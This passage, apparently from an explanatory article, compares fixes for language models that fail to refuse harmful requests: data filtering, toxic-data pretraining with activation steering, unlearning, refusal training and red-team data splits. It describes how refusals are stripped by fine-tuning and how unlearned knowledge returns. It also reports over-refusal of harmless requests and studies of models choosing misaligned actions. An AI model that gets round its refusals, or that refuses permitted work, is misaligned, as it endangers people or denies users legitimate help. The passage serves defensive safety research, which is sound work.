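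Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text did worse because it never saw harmful patterns and so couldn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The safe-only model also read a narrower range of text, and a 5-point difference between small models could be partly due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that rewriting and refusals helped than that filtering did damage. However, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also provides evidence that filtering does damage. With ordinary text generation, its least safe base models were trained on safe data alone, and its safest were those whose safety changes began 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining.

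The other experiment added bad text on purpose. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a cleaned web corpus and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, doing two training runs at each step. An automatic tool then rated the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

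| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Without detoxification, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model. It was less toxic after every detoxification method, although the gap was under 2 points after SFT. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan text. Increasing 4chan text beyond about 10 percent of the training data made steering less effective.

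Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. If it has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, their directions must overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. When E is high for toxicity, a push against toxicity also disturbs some other concept. In a toy model with N = 12 concepts and M = 4 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two concepts can't fall below √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44), or about 0.43. A concept that was rare in the toy model's training data began with more overlap than the others, and the excess shrank as its data increased. In the OLMo models, training on 4chan text raised the average accuracy of toxicity probes by only about 1 percentage point, but more of the probes became highly accurate.

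The study supports a claim about toxic language but provides little evidence about failed refusals, which are a different problem. Its one test with harmful requests used 200 of them under attack. Without steering, the two models answered about equally often (80 and 82 percent). With strong steering, the clean model answered 46 percent and the other answered 38.5 percent. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be noise, and the test involved no safety tuning.

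### A hypothesis about knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering worked well against knowledge of biological threats. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which a developer can find and remove. A propensity, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model can pick up the habit of helping from millions of harmless conversations, and it may need some exposure to harmful content to learn what to decline.

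They present this as speculation and offer one test. They took two finished models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on standard pretraining data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and attacked both in several ways. A language model graded the answers to 250 harmful requests for compliance and success. The filtered model resisted further training on harmful examples only slightly better than the standard one, and it was much more vulnerable to one type of prompt attack. Circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles activations, protected both models.

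This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison with the biology experiment is loose. The two sets of models differ in size, filter, training data and post-training, as well as in whether the target was knowledge or a propensity. O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending their result to large models. A cleaner test would filter for one kind of knowledge and one propensity in otherwise identical models, then give all of them the same safety tuning and attacks.

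In a 2026 study of knowledge filtering, Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, and that refusal training worked better after token removal. But after document filtering, refusal training generalized badly, and the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A crude filter can therefore make refusals harder to teach even when it successfully removes the knowledge.

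For propensity, Tice and colleagues found that filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, which a strict reading of the hypothesis would not predict. But adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked far better, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. Many of those documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. A model that has read nothing about such situations has never seen an AI do this. Maini and colleagues give a similar explanation for their safe-only model.

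Filtering probably has some effect on propensities, but the hypothesis is a reasonable working rule if it means only that filtering is a weak tool for changing them. The evidence favors fixing a failed refusal by adding good examples rather than deleting bad text.

### Adding refusals when the capability is the danger

The opposite mistake is to respond to a dangerous capability only by making the model refuse more often. This matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download and change. A developer that keeps the weights private can supplement refusals by monitoring requests and blocking some answers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies, and someone can remove the refusals with a little further training.

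The formula for expected harm shows the limit. Let s be the share of harmful requests that go to copies whose refusals someone has removed, with r and q as before. If answers are equally good in both kinds of copy,

expected harm per request = (1 − s)(1 − r)q + sq = q[1 − r(1 − s)].

Suppose q is 0.7 and a tenth of harmful requests go to altered copies. Raising the refusal rate from 95 to 99 percent cuts harm from the unaltered copies by four fifths, but total expected harm falls only from 0.102 to 0.076. Even perfect refusals would leave it at 0.07. Halving q would halve the total for any value of s.

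Unlearning is further training meant to lower q in an existing model by making it forget chosen material and keep the rest. Many methods suppress the material instead of removing it, because of what they optimize. RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford used for comparison, pushes a model's activations on the forbidden text toward a random vector and holds its activations on other text steady. A modest change that disrupts the route from a question to the stored answer can satisfy both aims, and nothing in the objective requires removing the answer itself.

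An ordinary test can't distinguish a model that has unlearned material from one that was trained without it. Before any tampering, the RMU model predicted medical text substantially worse than the filtered models did, so it appeared to have less medical knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on medical text, the RMU model's performance recovered sharply almost at once, whereas the filtered models improved gradually, as models do when learning something new. RMU's resistance also declined faster with model size than filtering's did. Siddiqui and colleagues cite several other evaluations in which unlearned material came back, sometimes after training that wasn't meant to restore it.

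Teaching the model falsehoods doesn't seem to work either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed machine-written documents full of false biology into mid-training, hoping to confuse the model about biological threats. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on their other tests it was no better than filtering alone, and sometimes worse.

A developer who hosts the model and fine-tunes it for customers has more options. Tian and colleagues propose SAFEHOLD, a method that builds refusal and a preference for safe responses into the fine-tuning objective. It protects a model only while the developer controls the training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) instead favors strengthening the model before customers' data arrives. It argues that repairing the model afterwards is hard because the provider may not know which examples did the damage, how they changed the model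 or what the next customer will train it on. Both approaches are useful because they make refusals last longer, but neither reduces the model's dangerous capability.

### Training on the red team's own requests

When a red team finds 200 requests that the model should have refused, the quickest fix is to write 200 refusals and train on them. The model will then refuse those requests, and its score on them will improve even if it has learned little about similar cases.

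Suppose the developer in the invented pump case trains one copy of the model this way. They train a second copy on a mix of varied refusals from the tool setting and harmless tool requests that the assistant carries out. The refusal rates in the table are also invented.

| Requests | Before | Trained on the red team's requests | Trained on varied examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team's 200 requests | 30% | 99% | 93% |
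| New harmful requests about other machinery | 31% | 48% | 91% |
| New harmful requests about fraud, with tools | 33% | 35% | 88% |
| Harmless requests about controllers | 2% | 24% | 4% |

Someone who looked only at the top row would choose the worse model. Its training data contained many controller requests, all ending in refusal, so the model could easily fit the data by refusing anything about controllers. The varied examples included harmless controller requests with ordinary answers, which ruled that shortcut out.

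There is little direct evidence for this mistake, but related findings support it. Siddiqui and colleagues note that models trained against one set of attacks often fail against others, even slightly different ones, and that refusal training can make models refuse harmless requests. In Anthropic's experiments, training on imitations of the tests lowered misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Habibi and colleagues saw over-refusal rise sharply after fine-tuning on a small dataset in which half the examples were refusals.

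A developer can avoid misleading itself by splitting the requests into training and test sets before any training. A random split isn't enough, because two wordings of the same request can end up in different sets. The developer should keep whole subjects, formats and languages out of the training data, and preferably have someone who hasn't seen that data write the final test. Even then, if the model refuses every one of 200 new requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5 percent.

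### Where removing data is the right repair

Deleting data is a good remedy when the data are post-training examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests. In OLMo 2, removing the highest-ranked preference pairs reduced harmful responses more than removing random pairs did, and SafeTulu made refusals harder to break. In *GradShield* (2026), fine-tuning a model on data that included harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 100 percent. Filtering out the examples that GradShield identified kept the rate at 7 percent, and the model scored just as well on its intended task.

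Those harmful examples were included deliberately, and the results on ordinary data are less clear. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to predict what misbehavior a dataset will cause and then to drop examples based on that prediction. The researchers tested this on UltraChat, a public chat dataset. On a multiple-choice test, their filter gave the smallest rise in misalignment for all four models, tied in one case with a simpler filter. On an automated audit of GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, but the margins of error overlapped. When a random half of the data was removed, misalignment rose by 0.21, so using less training data was not safer in itself.

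Deleting the visibly bad parts can also leave the cause behind. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a language model generated records of an agent working under instructions to behave badly. The researchers deleted the harmful actions and fine-tuned models on the rest, but the misalignment persisted. They suspect the tendency was spread through the data, perhaps in the agent's choice of tools or the order it used them, but they haven't shown this. If a whole source is tainted this way, a developer would do better to replace it than to clean it line by line.

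A separate reason to remove pretraining data is that some capabilities are so dangerous that no single safeguard is good enough. In that case the developer should also train refusals, because each safeguard covers a weakness of the other. Filtering still protects against someone who strips out the refusals, and refusals help when a user supplies the missing facts, which a filtered model can still read and apply.

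Refusals also stop a filtered model from making things up. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models ordinary health questions, some answers were fluent but false, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Wrong instructions about a dangerous substance could hurt the person who asked, or someone nearby. In the same study, document filtering made refusals harder to teach, so a developer who combines document filtering with refusal training should check that the model still refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones.

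### Capability control as a goal of its own

Siddiqui and colleagues think developers confuse these problems because they treat the control of capabilities as a by-product of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, since an explanation that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control, as they define it, sets limits that hold in every context, so detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal would be prohibited no matter who asked or why.

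They would enforce such limits in the training data, in the training itself, and in the deployed system, for example with input and output filters. Each can fail in its own way, so they recommend using all three. They also conjecture that most of the performance loss people blame on alignment comes from capability control, and they point to over-refusal as a sign of this. The conjecture is so far untested because developers usually train for both at once.

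The most serious objection is that a limit that ignores context is hard to apply when the same knowledge can be harmful or useful depending on context. The same virology underlies a dangerous pathogen and a vaccine, so a data filter can't cleanly remove one and keep the other. The developer would then still have to judge each request by its purpose, which alignment was supposed to handle. Siddiqui and colleagues list dual-use knowledge among their open problems and argue that imperfect control is still worth having.

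The objection weakens the promise of absolute limits more than it weakens the case for treating the goals separately. A team responsible only for refusals has little reason to measure what happens when refusals are gone. But the proposal should use its terms more carefully, because it counts a trained refusal as capability control even though the model still has the capability. The paper's distinction between suppressing a capability and removing it matters more for choosing a fix than the broader label of capability control.

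The methods for removing hazardous knowledge also raise a political worry because they can equally remove historical events or viewpoints, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out. A model can't repeat what it never learned unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Someone who alters public datasets can affect other companies' models without those companies knowing. This is a reason to publish a general description of what a filter removes, and to reserve filtering for narrow subjects where the danger is well established.

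### What the repairs cost

Tice and colleagues report that pretraining one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors. At an assumed $2 an hour, that cost $40,000, for a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Pretraining covered about 550 billion tokens and SFT about 4 billion. If processor time rises in proportion to tokens, SFT took about 145 hours, or $290.

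Finding the suspect examples adds little to the cost of a repair, since even the most expensive ranking of the OLMo 2 preference pairs cost about $500. A repair may not need more safety data either. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) train a selector to rank safety examples by quality and importance, and keep only a core subset. A developer could therefore try dozens of post-training repairs on models of this size for the price of one new pretraining run.

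The cost gap is probably narrower for commercial models, because companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not use. Repeating a long reinforcement learning stage could cost a large fraction of what pretraining costs. After a new pretraining run, the developer must also pay to redo post-training and every evaluation on the new base model.

The filter takes little computation but a more substantial amount of machine time. O'Brien and colleagues used 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half to filter their corpus. That is 2,880 processor-hours, roughly a seventh of what Tice and colleagues report for a pretraining run of the same size. The greater financial risk is having to pay for another run if the filter misses something.

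A propensity can be addressed without repeating pretraining. Tice and colleagues continued training a finished base model on 1 billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AIs. After post-training, that model chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. On the same assumption about compute, the extra training took about 36 processor-hours. The model's average score on seven ability tests was 2 points below the ordinary model's. Nothing comparable exists yet for dangerous knowledge, because adding documents late in training can't remove what a model has already learned.

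### Choosing a fix

The table below applies once the investigator has measured answer quality with a helpful-only model. One finding can match several rows. For example, a model that has too much dangerous knowledge and also lacks refusals in the setting where it failed needs both repairs. If two rows fit equally well, the investigator should first run the test that takes fewer resources, which is nearly always the one on post-training data.

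| Symptom | Deciding test | Likely cause | Suitable fix | Check that the fix worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses in chat but complies with tools or in another language | Count safety examples in the failing setting, add some, and compare with the same number of extra chat refusals | Coverage gap | Varied refusals with reasons, plus harmless requests with ordinary answers | It refuses new subjects in that setting and still answers harmless requests |
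| Refusals weaken during one stage of post-training | Repeat the stage without the highest-ranked examples, and again without a random set of the same size | Reward gap from labels or a grader that favors compliance | Remove or relabel the examples and correct the grader | Harmful answers fall further than with random removal, and other abilities hold |
| Refusals weaken although every example in the stage was harmless | Repeat the stage with a few safety examples added | Training that never rewards refusal | Keep safety examples in the mix throughout the stage | Refusals survive the whole stage and further harmless fine-tuning |
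| Answers are expert and dangerous once someone removes the refusals | Compare how fast the model and one that never saw the material learn it | Knowledge from pretraining or mid-training | Keep the weights private for now, then filter the next model's data and train refusals too | The new model relearns as slowly as one that never knew |
| Answers are dangerous only when the model has search results or documents | Repeat the request without them | Information in the prompt | Controls on retrieval, and refusals that hold when documents are present | It refuses with the documents supplied |
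| The model complies but the answer is useless | Have a specialist grade the helpful-only model's answer | Failed refusal without the capability | Repair the refusal and leave the pretraining data alone | It refuses new requests, and a retest of the next model shows whether answers have improved |
| The red team's score improves but new failures keep appearing | Test subjects and formats that stayed out of training | Training on the test requests | Replace them with broader examples and write a new test | Refusal rates are similar on old and new requests |
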